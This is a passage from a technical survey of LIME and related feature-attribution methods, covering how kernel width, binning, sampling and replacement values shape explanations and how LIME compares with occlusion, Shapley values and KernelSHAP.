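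In the public package's version for tabular data, the kernel width has no effect on the coefficients of a linear model, so this failure can't occur. But changing the number of bins can also make a coefficient zero. For f = 2x with five bins, the middle bin runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and has an average output of exactly 1, the same as the overall average, so the coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg show this for a linear model with ten features and an instance near the middle of the data. LIME finds clearly nonzero coefficients with four bins, but all ten are close to zero with five.

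The weights also jump at the edges of bins. With four bins and f = 2x, x = 0.49 gets a weight of −0.33 and x = 0.51 gets +0.33, although the model's outputs for the two are almost equal. Instances that fall in the same bin for every feature get the same explanation, and the surrogate must also give them the same output. In the top bin, the surrogate's output is always 1.75, while the model's runs from 1.5 to 2, and more samples can't remove this error.

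For non-linear models, the kernel width matters in the package too. On another wine-quality model, the coefficient of one feature changes sign as the kernel widens, just as the coefficient of "good" did in the two-word review. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels to avoid the range of widths where coefficients shrink and change sign, and they consider the default satisfactory. But a wide kernel gives distant samples a lot of weight, which can affect explanations of decision trees.

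A decision tree on numerical features cuts the input space into boxes and gives every input in a box the same output. Because coefficients add up across models, studying one box is enough. For example, suppose a model has two features with four bins each, and returns 1 when both features are in their top bins and 0 otherwise. If the instance has x₁ in its top bin and x₂ in its bottom bin, the model returns 0. Changing x₁ alone would not change this output, because x₂ is not in its top bin.

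With a wide kernel, LIME nevertheless gives x₁ a coefficient of +0.25. The model returns 1 only for samples with both x₁ and x₂ in their top bins, and a quarter of the samples with x₁ in its top bin meet that condition. The default kernel lowers the coefficient only slightly, to about +0.22. The explanation therefore attributes to x₁ an influence that it has only for inputs quite different from the one being explained.

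Garreau and von Luxburg found this artefact in a tree fitted to a single bump. When an instance was far from the bump but lined up with it on one feature, LIME still gave that feature a large coefficient, even though the tree was flat around the instance. The researchers expect the problem to be less visible with many features, because such alignments are rarer. They also suggest measuring distance by the actual values as well as by the bins.

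### Words and patches

LIME for text has no bins, so it avoids the problem of comparing ranges, but its coefficients still depend on how it deletes words. Mardaoui and Garreau worked out the limit of these coefficients for a model that returns 1 if several given words are all present and 0 otherwise. The given words get large positive coefficients, and all other words get coefficients close to zero. If the model checks for only one word, that word's coefficient is exactly 1 and the others are exactly 0.

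Their formulas also give the sizes. In a long text with a wide kernel, each of m required words gets about

6 / ((m + 1)(m + 2))

which is 1 for one word, 0.5 for two and 0.3 for three.

Mardaoui and Garreau apply the result to a small decision tree that returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In a review with all three words, deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1, so deleting one word at a time shows no effect. The tree's output equals the test for "food", plus the test for the other two words, minus the test for all three. By additivity, LIME still gives "food" a weight of about 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and each of the other words about 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. In 100 runs on a real review with 35 distinct words, the LIME package's coefficients matched the exact predictions for its default settings.

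The list of weights doesn't show how the words combine. If a model returns 1 only when two words are both present, LIME gives each word a coefficient of 0.5. It gives the same coefficients if the model adds 0.5 for each of the two words it finds. For a text with only one of the words, the first model returns 0 and the second returns 0.5. A reader could tell the models apart by the intercept or by the measure of fit, R², but not by the coefficients.

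For linear text models, LIME's coefficient for each word is roughly 1.36 times the model's own coefficient times the word's TF-IDF score, which is high for words that are frequent in this text and rare in others. The factor is above 1 because these models rescale each text's vector of scores to a fixed length, so deleting some words raises the scores of the rest.

For images, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) show in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that a patch's wide-kernel coefficient is twice the difference between the average output with the patch visible and the overall average. This is the formula for tables with p = 2, since a patch is either on or off. The coefficient therefore depends on what replaces the patch when it is off. A patch of even colour hardly changes when LIME paints it in its own average colour, so its coefficient is close to zero even if the classifier relies on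 it.

Garreau and Mardaoui also studied a simple shape detector, which returns 1 if all the pixels of a given shape are bright. With black as the replacement colour and a wide kernel, a shape that falls inside one patch gives that patch a coefficient of 1. A shape spread over m patches gives each of them 1/2^(m − 1), so two patches get 0.5 each and three get 0.25. A patch that contains only one pixel of the shape gets the same coefficient as the others. The detector has the same logic as the test for several words, but three words get 0.3 each instead of 0.25, entirely because LIME samples texts and images differently.

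The image analysis links LIME to integrated gradients, a method that needs the model's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each pixel. Integrated gradients follows a straight path from a reference image to the original, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. If the reference is the image with all its patches painted over, the sum of these values over a patch equals LIME's coefficient for a linear model. For other smooth models, the sum and the coefficient should be similar as long as the model is close to linear between the reference and the original.

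Garreau and Mardaoui tested this on 1,000 images per network, comparing the five patches with the largest positive coefficients under each method. They divided the number of patches on both lists by the number on at least one. Identical lists score 1, and a random list would score about 0.05.

| Network | Layers | Overlap of the top five patches |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, small images | 1 | 0.99 |
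| Deeper networks, small images | 4 to 12 | 0.81 to 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | 88 | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | 121 | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | 159 | 0.35 |

A score of 0.35 means that two or three of the five patches are the same. That is far above chance, although the coefficients differ considerably. Garreau and Mardaoui looked at the images and found that even when the two methods chose different patches, the patches were close together. The link between the methods does not hold for a random forest. A tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient and integrated gradients are zero almost everywhere, while LIME still produces nonzero coefficients.

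### Explanations as averages of outputs

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) treats an explanation as a statistic of a function, much as a mean is a statistic of a dataset. This view suits LIME, whose weight of −0.33 for the second bin correctly summarises f = 2x but is useful only to someone who knows what the weight measures.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, make the idea precise for feature attribution in general. They consider methods whose numbers for a sum of models equal the sum of the numbers for each model, and change little when the model's outputs change little. For continuous models, each number from such a method is an integral of the model's outputs over the space of possible inputs, in effect a weighted sum in which some weights may be negative. The methods differ only in how they distribute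 these weights over the inputs.

LIME has both properties in the limit of many samples. For an instance in the second bin of f = 2x, it puts positive weight on the outputs inside that bin and an equal amount of negative weight on the outputs outside it. Gradients fit the scheme less easily because they depend on how the output changes at a point.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also examine the common requirement that attributions add up exactly to the difference between the model's output for the instance and its output for some baseline input. Combined with additivity and zeros for unused features, this requirement means that when the model is close to linear, each feature must get roughly its slope times its distance from the baseline. They consider the requirement too restrictive. LIME for tabular data does not satisfy it, because all instances in a bin share the same coefficients while the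 model's outputs for them differ.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey 105 works and argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that its results can be interpreted only in light of them. LIME's main assumption is the choice of altered inputs and their weights. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report such choices along with their heatmaps and rankings.

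### Testing LIME on models already understood

In the original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues studied the same question experimentally by running LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words per review. They called those words the gold features. Recall is the share of gold features that an explanation includes. If a prediction depends on eight words and LIME lists seven of them, recall is 7/8, or 88%.

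LIME's average recall was above 90%. A rival method that approximated the whole classifier with a single smooth function, then took the ten words with the steepest gradients, did much worse. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the function approximated the classifier poorly because there were so many possible words.

LIME's success is unsurprising given the later mathematics. In both kinds of model, words the model doesn't use get coefficients near zero, and words it does use generally get larger ones. The list can hold every gold feature, since it has ten places and there are at most ten gold features.

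Such a test is most useful when a method fails it. Garreau and von Luxburg ask how anyone could trust a method on a deep image classifier if it can't explain a simple linear model. A pass is weaker evidence, because recall ignores the size and sign of the coefficients. On f = 2x, the −0.33 in the second bin would count as a success because x is the feature the model uses.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau analysed recall for linear models and found that many different attributions achieve the best possible score. Their conditions for that score apply only to the features that matter, so a method that marked every feature as important would also get 100%. The ten-word limit prevented this in the 2016 test, but a fuller test would also measure precision, the share of listed features that the model uses. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also note a more basic limitation, which is that recall requires a known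 list of the right features, and one is not always available. No such list exists for Inception, so the test can't show whether LIME's success on ten-word models carries over to it.

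## How the choice of perturbed inputs changes the explanation

The formulas for LIME's coefficients give the values the method would produce with unlimited samples. In practice, a user usually runs LIME once, with a few thousand samples, the default kernel width, and altered inputs that may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The samples, the kernel width and the kind of alteration can each change the explanation, even for the same model and input. Researchers have proposed many variants of LIME to reduce these effects.

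### Random samples and unstable lists

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same input give slightly different coefficients. LIME lists only the features with the largest coefficients, so when several are close in size, these differences can change which features it lists.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) made an early measurement of this effect in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* by running LIME up to 100 times on the same input and counting how often it selected each feature. On simulated data with eight features, the top three varied from run to run. But on one newsgroup post, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. In 50 runs on a model that imitated COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, it consistently selected age, race, prior offences, juvenile felonies and days in jail. The reliability of a single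 run therefore depends on the model and the input, and the user can't judge it from that run alone.

To measure agreement, later studies mostly use the Jaccard index, the overlap score that Garreau and Mardaoui used for image patches. Two lists of five features with three in common score 3/7, or 0.43.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) explained a neural network that predicts sepsis in intensive-care patients. The network reads 25 measurements for each of 24 hours, which gives LIME 600 features. They ran both LIME and their own variant, S-LIME, 20 times on each of two patients, with 1,000 samples per run.

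| Length of list | LIME, patient 1 | S-LIME, patient 1 | LIME, patient 2 | S-LIME, patient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

For a list of one feature, the index is the share of pairs of runs that agree. About two thirds of the pairs disagreed on which feature mattered most. This is a hard case for LIME, with fewer than two samples per feature, but the public package draws 5,000 samples by default. Zhou and colleagues also chose features with the lasso, which tends to select irrelevant ones early.

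S-LIME adds a stopping test. The lasso brings in features one at a time, each time taking the one that correlates most with whatever the surrogate has not yet explained. Suppose the two leading candidates have correlations c₁ and c₂, measured on n samples. S-LIME accepts the leader only if a fresh set of n samples would very probably keep the two in the same order, which requires

c₁ − c₂ > Z × √(2v/n)

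Here v is the variance of the difference for a single sample, and Z depends on the chosen confidence (1.645 for 95%). The 2 accounts for the imagined repeat being as noisy as the present run. If the gap is too small, S-LIME calculates how many samples would make that gap sufficient, draws them and starts again. If the gap is half the required size, S-LIME needs four times as many samples, so 1,000 becomes 4,000.

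When two features matter equally, no number of samples will separate them, so the user has to cap the number of samples. With a cap of 10,000, S-LIME gave the same first four features in all 20 runs on a breast tumour classifier, but the fifth alternated between two measurements with almost the same effect. The cap for the sepsis network was 100,000, a hundred times the number of queries in the plain LIME runs.

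Another approach is to report the noise instead of removing it. BayesLIME, from *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020), treats the model's output as a weighted sum of features plus a random error, which may be larger for distant samples. It then calculates a range of plausible values for each coefficient, centred on the value LIME would give. For one COMPAS record, the ranges from 100 samples overlapped so much that no feature clearly ranked first, but with 2,000 samples "Female" clearly did.

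The same calculation gives the number of extra samples needed to reach a chosen precision:

extra samples = 4s² / (π̄ × (W/z)²) − S

S is the number of samples so far, s² is the surrogate's average weighted squared error on them, π̄ is their average weight, W is the margin of error the user accepts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With s² = 0.01 and π̄ = 0.5, a margin of 0.02 takes about 770 samples in total and a margin of 0.01 takes about 3,070. For images of the handwritten digit 4, Slack and colleagues found that the number needed ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the precision. A fixed default therefore uses more samples than necessary for some images and far too few for others. Slack and colleagues also reduce the number of queries by choosing the altered inputs for which the surrogate's predictions are most uncertain. On photographs of French bulldogs, the explanation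 stabilized within a couple of hundred queries with this method, compared with more than 1,000 with random sampling.

To check the ranges, Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 samples and compared them with coefficients from 10,000. Depending on the dataset, the intervals contained the 10,000-sample coefficient between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time. But that coefficient also comes from LIME and can misrepresent the model. For the model f = 2x, more samples would shrink the interval around −0.33 in the second bin, even though the slope is 2. A narrow interval means that more samples would probably change the coefficient little, but a reader can easily take it to mean that the coefficient describes the model well.

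*BayLIME* (2020) also uses Bayesian statistics, but adds prior knowledge about the features from outside the samples. This made repeated explanations more consistent and less sensitive to the kernel settings. However, part of the explanation no longer comes from the model's outputs, so if the prior knowledge is wrong, the explanation can be consistently wrong.

Drawing more samples does not always make explanations much more stable. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, explained one image twice with different random seeds and 16,384 samples each, and the two explanations overlapped by less than 0.4. They attribute this to the sample weights. In their version of the kernel, each missing patch multiplies a sample's weight by e^(−1/σ²), which is about one ten-millionth at a kernel width of 0.25. With 20 patches, only about two samples in 100,000 are missing one patch or none, and a sample missing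 ten has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a slight penalty on the coefficients then outweighs the data and pulls every coefficient towards zero.

This diagnosis does not directly apply to the public package, which uses the same width of 0.25 for images but measures cosine distance. With that distance, an image missing half its patches still has a weight of about 0.5. The problem arises when someone narrows the kernel to make the explanation more local.

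Tan and colleagues' remedy, GLIME-Binomial, builds the weighting into the sampling. It keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and weights all samples equally. With enough samples it gives the same coefficients as LIME, but it converges much faster because it doesn't query the model on images that would get almost no weight. At a kernel width σ of 1, it keeps 73% of the patches. But at 0.25, only about two samples in a million would differ from the original image, so the user still has to choose a wider kernel.

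### The size of the neighbourhood

Narrowing the kernel increases the sampling noise. In the bound that Garreau and Mardaoui proved for images, the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows with d⁷ × e^(4/ν²), where d is the number of patches and ν is the kernel width. Reducing the width from 0.5 to 0.25 multiplies the bound by about 7 × 10²⁰. The bound is very loose, but narrower kernels do need more samples for the same accuracy.

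A wider kernel makes the coefficients more stable but may change their meaning. For example, the coefficient of the word "came" changes sign at a width slightly below the package's default of 0.25, a default that Mardaoui and Garreau do not find satisfactory. Neither the review nor the classifier determines which width is correct.

Choosing the kernel width that gives the best fit would favour very narrow kernels, because most smooth models are nearly linear over a small enough region. At those widths, the coefficients are noisiest and describe only tiny changes in the input. OptiLIME, a variant from 2020, searches for a width that balances fit against stability. The user must still decide how much weight to give each, and as Zhou and colleagues point out, the method does not improve stability at any given width.

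A deeper problem is that sampling with different spreads can give different correct answers. In simulated data from Zhang and colleagues, a decision tree used the first three features to divide the inputs into six groups, and within each group another rule based on three features decided the label. When LIME drew samples as widely spread as the training data, it mostly listed the features that divide the groups. When Zhang and colleagues cut the spread to a tenth for an input in one of the groups, LIME found the three features that decide the label within that group.

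A bank's model might work the same way, with one formula for employees and another for the self-employed. For an employee, an explanation from a wide neighbourhood would highlight her type of employment, while one from a narrow neighbourhood would highlight her salary. Both affect the decision, so the right choice depends on whether she wants to know why the employee formula applied to her or which inputs affected its result.

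In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) take the stricter view that a local explanation should leave out features the model does not use for that input. They consider a model that returns a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ when x₆ is at most zero, and a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ otherwise. For an input with x₆ = −1, they argue that the explanation should leave out x₃ and x₄. LIME has trouble doing this because the model uses x₃ and x₄ for samples in which x₆ is positive. In this example, their rule would settle the width, since samples would have to stay on the same side of zero. But the user would have to know where the model switches formulas, which is part of what an explanation of a black-box model is supposed to reveal. Their method, R-LOCO, avoids the problem by grouping inputs for which the same features matter. It needs the true outcomes and trains an extra model without each feature in turn, so it requires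 much more than querying the model being explained.

Some researchers instead keep a fairly wide neighbourhood and use a nonlinear surrogate. HF-LIME, from *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025), builds its surrogate from hinge functions such as max(0, x − t), which is zero up to a threshold t and then rises in a straight line. Several hinges together can follow a curve. HF-LIME also draws its samples directly from a ball around the input instead of sampling widely and reweighting. It takes this step from LEMON, an earlier variant with a linear surrogate. The next table gives the root-mean-square error in the predicted probability for a neural network that classifies wines by 13 features.

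| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

Over five datasets and three types of model, HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, so most of the improvement came from better sampling and the rest from the hinges. The comparison favours the newer methods, because the test points came from the same kind of ball as their training samples, while LIME's training samples came from outside that kind of ball. At LIME's default width, which Shrestha and colleagues consider too large to count as local, even HF-LIME had an error of about 0.2.

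Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, used a more flexible surrogate. They fit an ordinary decision tree to LIME's samples, rewrote it as a small neural network with gradual transitions instead of yes/no tests, and trained it further to adjust the thresholds and outputs. The black-box model was a network with four hidden layers. They measured fidelity by R², and stability by the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs, where 1 means that the coefficients keep the same proportions.

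| Dataset | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, tree | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had the highest fidelity on seven of the eight datasets, with an average of 0.75, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary tree and 0.51 for the linear surrogate. On the eighth, Ames Housing, a linear surrogate was enough and the trees did worse. On California Housing, an ordinary tree provided nearly all of the gain.

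The neural tree was less stable than the linear surrogate on every dataset, most clearly on Digits. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some variation between runs can help find a more faithful explanation. That may be true for someone who runs the method many times and compares the results, but a user who runs it once gets only one of the possible explanations. Fidelity also does not measure readability, and by fidelity alone the best surrogate would be a copy of the black-box model. The neural tree is harder to read than a list of ten coefficients, because its network of softened tests needs some explaining.

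### Inputs that never occur in use

Training shapes a model's outputs on inputs that resemble the training data, but its outputs on other inputs may follow no sensible pattern. LIME queries the model on many of these off-distribution inputs. Deleting words can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", and sampling each feature separately can produce a 22-year-old with 30 years in her present job. The surrogate is fitted to the model's outputs on these inputs too, so a coefficient may reflect behaviour that never occurs in use. A developer can also build a harmful model that looks harmless when tested this way.

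For images, the explanation also depends on the value used to replace pixels. Every sample is a mixture of the original picture and its painted-over version, so LIME only tests changes toward that version. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Tan and colleagues found that the samples' distance from the original image was about 0.7 times the norm of its pixel vector.

One proposal is to draw samples from a distribution centred on the original input, for example by adding random noise, so that no replacement value is needed. But the coefficients then describe the effect of small changes, and approach the model's gradient as the noise shrinks. They no longer measure what happens when part of the picture is missing. The method also has no obvious counterpart for text, since a word such as "not" is either present or absent.

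For text, a language model can replace the words that are switched off. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, January 2026) still begins with a row of on/off switches for the words, and each row produces one text. The language model must keep the switched-on words exactly as they are and replace the others so that the text stays fluent. An earlier method, LLiMe, lets a language model paraphrase freely, which can change vocabulary, tone and sentence structure at once and makes it hard to tell which change affected the output.

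LIME-LLM generates only 20 texts per explanation. The language model must replace words so that half of the texts keep the classifier's label and the other half move towards a different one. For the second half, the instructions forbid synonyms for important words. "The movie was bad" might become "The movie was dull" in the first half and "The movie was superb" in the second. LIME-LLM weights each text by its similarity to the original in wording and meaning, then fits a linear surrogate as usual.

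Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 short texts, 50 each from tasks of classifying sentiment, detecting hate speech and spotting ungrammatical sentences. The classifiers were versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, and had labelled all 150 texts correctly. The score is the probability that a word that human annotators marked as a reason for the label gets a higher coefficient than an unmarked word. Random coefficients would score 0.5. Of the methods compared, only integrated gradients needs access to the inside of the classifier.

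| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scored highest on all three tasks, but LIME's scores are strange. Mihaila and colleagues attribute its grammar score of 0.255 to broken sentences carrying no signal about grammar, but a method with no signal would score about 0.5. Reversing LIME's ranking of words would raise the score to 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's, and would also beat LIME-LLM on hate speech. A consistent reversal suggests a cause other than noise, perhaps the sign of the coefficients or the class they refer to.

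The score also measures agreement with people, which is different from fidelity to the classifier. If a classifier relies on "Posting" and "Host", as the newsgroup classifier in the original LIME paper did, a correct explanation lists those words and scores badly. A language model whose output reflects human judgments about which words carry sentiment could improve the score regardless of which words the classifier uses. This could happen in LIME-LLM, because it preferentially replaces words that already seem important when it generates the label-changing texts.

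The choice of language model matters too. The sentiment score was 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the generator and 0.578 with GPT-4.1, using the same classifier and texts. A LIME-LLM coefficient measures a word's effect relative to the replacements the generator chose. Replacing "bad" with "dull" may hardly change the output, while replacing it with "superb" may change it a lot. The size of the coefficient therefore depends on the even split between the two kinds of instruction, much as an image coefficient depends on the replacement colour.

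LIME-LLM with Claude took about 23 seconds per text. LLiMe took more than four minutes and failed on 86% of the hate-speech examples, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases. LIME-LLM's 20 samples are very few for a longer text. With 25 distinct words, there are more coefficients than samples, so the samples alone can't determine the coefficients, and the result also depends on the penalty applied to them.

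For tabular data, a method can learn how the features depend on one another and generate only plausible records. CALIME does this by estimating causal relations between the features. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, compared it with LIME on 18 neural networks, three for each of six datasets. CALIME's average R² was 0.61, against 0.50 for LIME. But when they added a little noise to the input, the overlap between CALIME's new and original top five features was only 0.44, compared with 0.88 for LIME. CALIME also took nearly a minute or more per explanation, while LIME took a fraction of a second. It also needs a suitable dataset to learn from.

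Khadka and colleagues' own method, ABLE, concentrates on the decision boundary, where the model's label changes. If all the samples near an input get the same label, it is hard to learn from them what would change that label. ABLE starts with 150 points close to the input. For each one, it searches for the smallest change that flips the label, then for the smallest change to the resulting point that flips it back. This gives a pair of nearly identical points on opposite sides of the boundary. ABLE then fits a logistic regression to all the pairs and uses it as the surrogate. For the refused loan applicant, each pair would be two almost identical invented applicants, one refused and the other approved.

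The best of ABLE's four versions had an average R² of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME. The gap was largest on a dataset of forest types, where ABLE scored 0.972 and LIME scored 0.026 on one network. LIME did better on one network for predicting income, scoring 0.946, while no version of ABLE scored above 0.874. In the same comparison, GLIME had the same average fidelity as LIME and was only slightly more stable.

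However, Khadka and colleagues scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's neighbourhood extended only 0.2 standard deviations from the input, and most models are nearly linear over so short a distance. When they widened it to 1 standard deviation, average fidelity over the four versions fell only from 0.91 to 0.89, but LIME's samples typically lie several standard deviations from the input. Part of ABLE's advantage therefore comes from fitting an easier region.

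Three of the four versions of ABLE use the model's gradients to search for the boundary, so they are not pedagogical explanations in the strict sense. The version that uses only queries had an average R² of 0.831 and took two to four seconds per explanation. ABLE does not guarantee realistic inputs either. The tests encoded categories as numbers and shifted those numbers slightly, so a sample could fall between two categories, which no real record does. Even with ordinary numerical features, the smallest change that flips a label may be one that no real applicant would show.

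## Occlusion, Shapley values and other perturbation methods

LIME is one of many methods that remove parts of an input and record how the model's output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 of them and finds that three choices define each method: how to remove a feature, which quantity to record, and how to summarise the results. These choices can be combined freely, and Covert and colleagues tested more than 60 new combinations.

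### Three choices behind each method

Most models need a complete input, so removing a feature usually means replacing it. The simplest replacement value is zero, which turns a pixel black. Other methods draw values from the rest of the dataset and average the outputs. Unusually, when LIME for tables removes an applicant's income, it draws a new income from any bin except the one containing the original, so the replacement still depends on what the applicant earns. Covert and colleagues argue that this does not fully remove the feature.

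They favour averaging the output over the likely values of the missing features, given the features that remain. If a 22-year-old's years in the present job are missing, for example, the likely values are low. They prove that no other way of removing features respects both the laws of probability and the real distribution of the data. But the likely values are hard to estimate, and this approach can give credit to features that the model never uses. Suppose the bank's model uses income and ignores tax paid. Tax paid shows roughly what someone earns, so when income is missing, adding tax paid changes the expected output.

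Most methods record the model's prediction, but some record its error. Suppose an applicant's income lowers her predicted probability of repayment, and she later fails to repay. A method that records the prediction gives income a negative score, while one that records the error gives it a positive score because income reduced the error.

With d features there are 2ᵈ possible sets of features to keep, which gives too many outputs for a reader to take in, so the last choice is how to summarize them.

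| Method | Replacement for a removed feature | Quantity recorded | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zero | Prediction | Change when one feature goes |
| LIME, images | A fixed colour | Prediction | Coefficients of a fitted sum |
| LIME, tables | A value from another bin or category | Prediction | Coefficients of a fitted sum |
| KernelSHAP | Values from other rows of the dataset | Prediction | Shapley value |
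| RISE | Zero | Prediction | Average output while the feature is visible |
| Permutation test | Values from other rows of the dataset | Error over a whole dataset | Change when one feature goes |

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature at a time and puts it back before removing the next. A feature's score is the output for the full input minus the output without that feature. For the review "not good", the sentiment model returned 0.1, against 0.9 for "good", 0.4 for "not" and 0.5 for an empty text. The scores are therefore

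good: 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3

not: 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8

Occlusion takes little compute, since it needs only one query per feature and one for the original input. Its scores are also easy to interpret. For example, deleting "good" from this review would raise the output by 0.3. But the sum of the scores is not useful. It is −1.1, although the review's output is only 0.4 below that of the empty text, because each score includes the full effect of the two words' interaction and the sum counts it twice.

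Occlusion understates the importance of features when any one of them is enough to produce the prediction, a weakness it shares with RULENEG. If a bank's model refuses anyone with either large debts or two missed payments, an applicant with both gets a score of zero for each, because removing only one doesn't change the refusal.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a model, it adds the features one by one, records how much each changes the output when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. "Not good" has two orders. If "good" comes first, it moves the output from 0.5 to 0.9. If it comes after "not", it moves the output from 0.4 to 0.1. So

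good: (0.4 − 0.3) / 2 = +0.05

not: (−0.1 − 0.8) / 2 = −0.45

The general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only those features are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i.

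The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the output that has all of these properties:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the output with all features minus the output with none.
- Symmetry: two features that always have the same effect get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Additivity: the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each.

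Sarpong and Commey set out why these four leave no freedom, and the argument is easy to follow on "not good". The model's four outputs are the same as those of the sum

0.5 + 0.4 × ("good" present?) − 0.1 × ("not" present?) − 0.7 × (both present?)

By additivity, we can divide each term separately. The 0.4 must go to "good" and the −0.1 to "not", because the other word is a dummy in that term. In the last term the two words play the same role, so each gets −0.35. The total is 0.4 − 0.35 = +0.05 for "good" and −0.1 − 0.35 = −0.45 for "not". Every function of on/off features is a sum of terms like these, so the four properties always determine the scores.

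A reader may not find Shapley values useful. The score of +0.05 for "good" does not show the word's interaction with "not", and neither did LIME's coefficient. In tables, the Shapley value, like LIME's coefficient, does not measure the model's slope. For example, the model f = 2x has a slope of 2, but if x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the Shapley value at x = 0.3 is the output of 0.6 minus the average output of 1, or −0.4.

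### KernelSHAP and LIME's regression

Twenty features already have about a million subsets, so exact Shapley values are rarely practical with query access alone. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating them. The model-agnostic member, KernelSHAP, draws random rows of switches and fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, but it gives each sample the weight

weight(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

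where S is the set of features that are on and C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With all samples included, the coefficients of this regression are exactly the Shapley values.

The formula divides by zero when all features are on or all are off. KernelSHAP instead requires the surrogate to match the model exactly in these two cases, which guarantees efficiency. Among the other samples, the weight is highest for those that keep nearly all or nearly none of the features. With ten features, a sample that keeps one or nine has weight 0.1, and a sample that keeps five has weight 0.0014. LIME's weights, by contrast, keep falling as more features are removed.

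Other kernels turn LIME's regression into other methods. Covert and colleagues show that if the kernel gives weight only to the original input and the samples with one feature missing, the coefficients are the occlusion scores. If it weights all samples equally, the coefficients are Banzhaf values, another measure from game theory. These average a feature's effect over all sets of the other features, rather than over all orders of adding features as Shapley values do.

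| Method | "good" | "not" | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −0.3 | −0.8 | Effect of deleting the word from the review |
| LIME, narrower kernel | −0.16 | −0.66 | Average effect, mostly with the other word in place |
| LIME, equal weights | +0.05 | −0.45 | Average effect over all sets of other words |
| Shapley value | +0.05 | −0.45 | Average effect over all orders of adding words |

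All four rows correctly describe the same model and review. A reader needs occlusion to edit the review, and the Shapley value to divide the difference between the model's outputs for the review and for an empty text into two parts.

The last two methods give the same word scores here only because the text has two words. Each word has two effects, one with the other word present and one with it absent, and both methods weight them equally. The fitted sums still have different intercepts. KernelSHAP's is 0.5, the output for the empty text, and LIME's is 0.675. With three words, each word has four effects. Equal-weight LIME gives each effect a quarter of the weight, but the Shapley value gives a third each to the effects of adding the word first and adding it last, and a sixth each to the other two.

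Two simple models applied to a text that contains three given words show the difference. The table lists the score of each of these words.

| Model | Occlusion | Shapley value | LIME, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 1 only if all three words are present | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Returns 1 if at least one of them is present | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Only the Shapley values add up to 1, the model's output. But neither they nor LIME's coefficients differ between the two models, while the occlusion scores differ completely. Averaging over many sets avoids the false zeros of occlusion but hides how the features combine.

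### Random masks and Anchors

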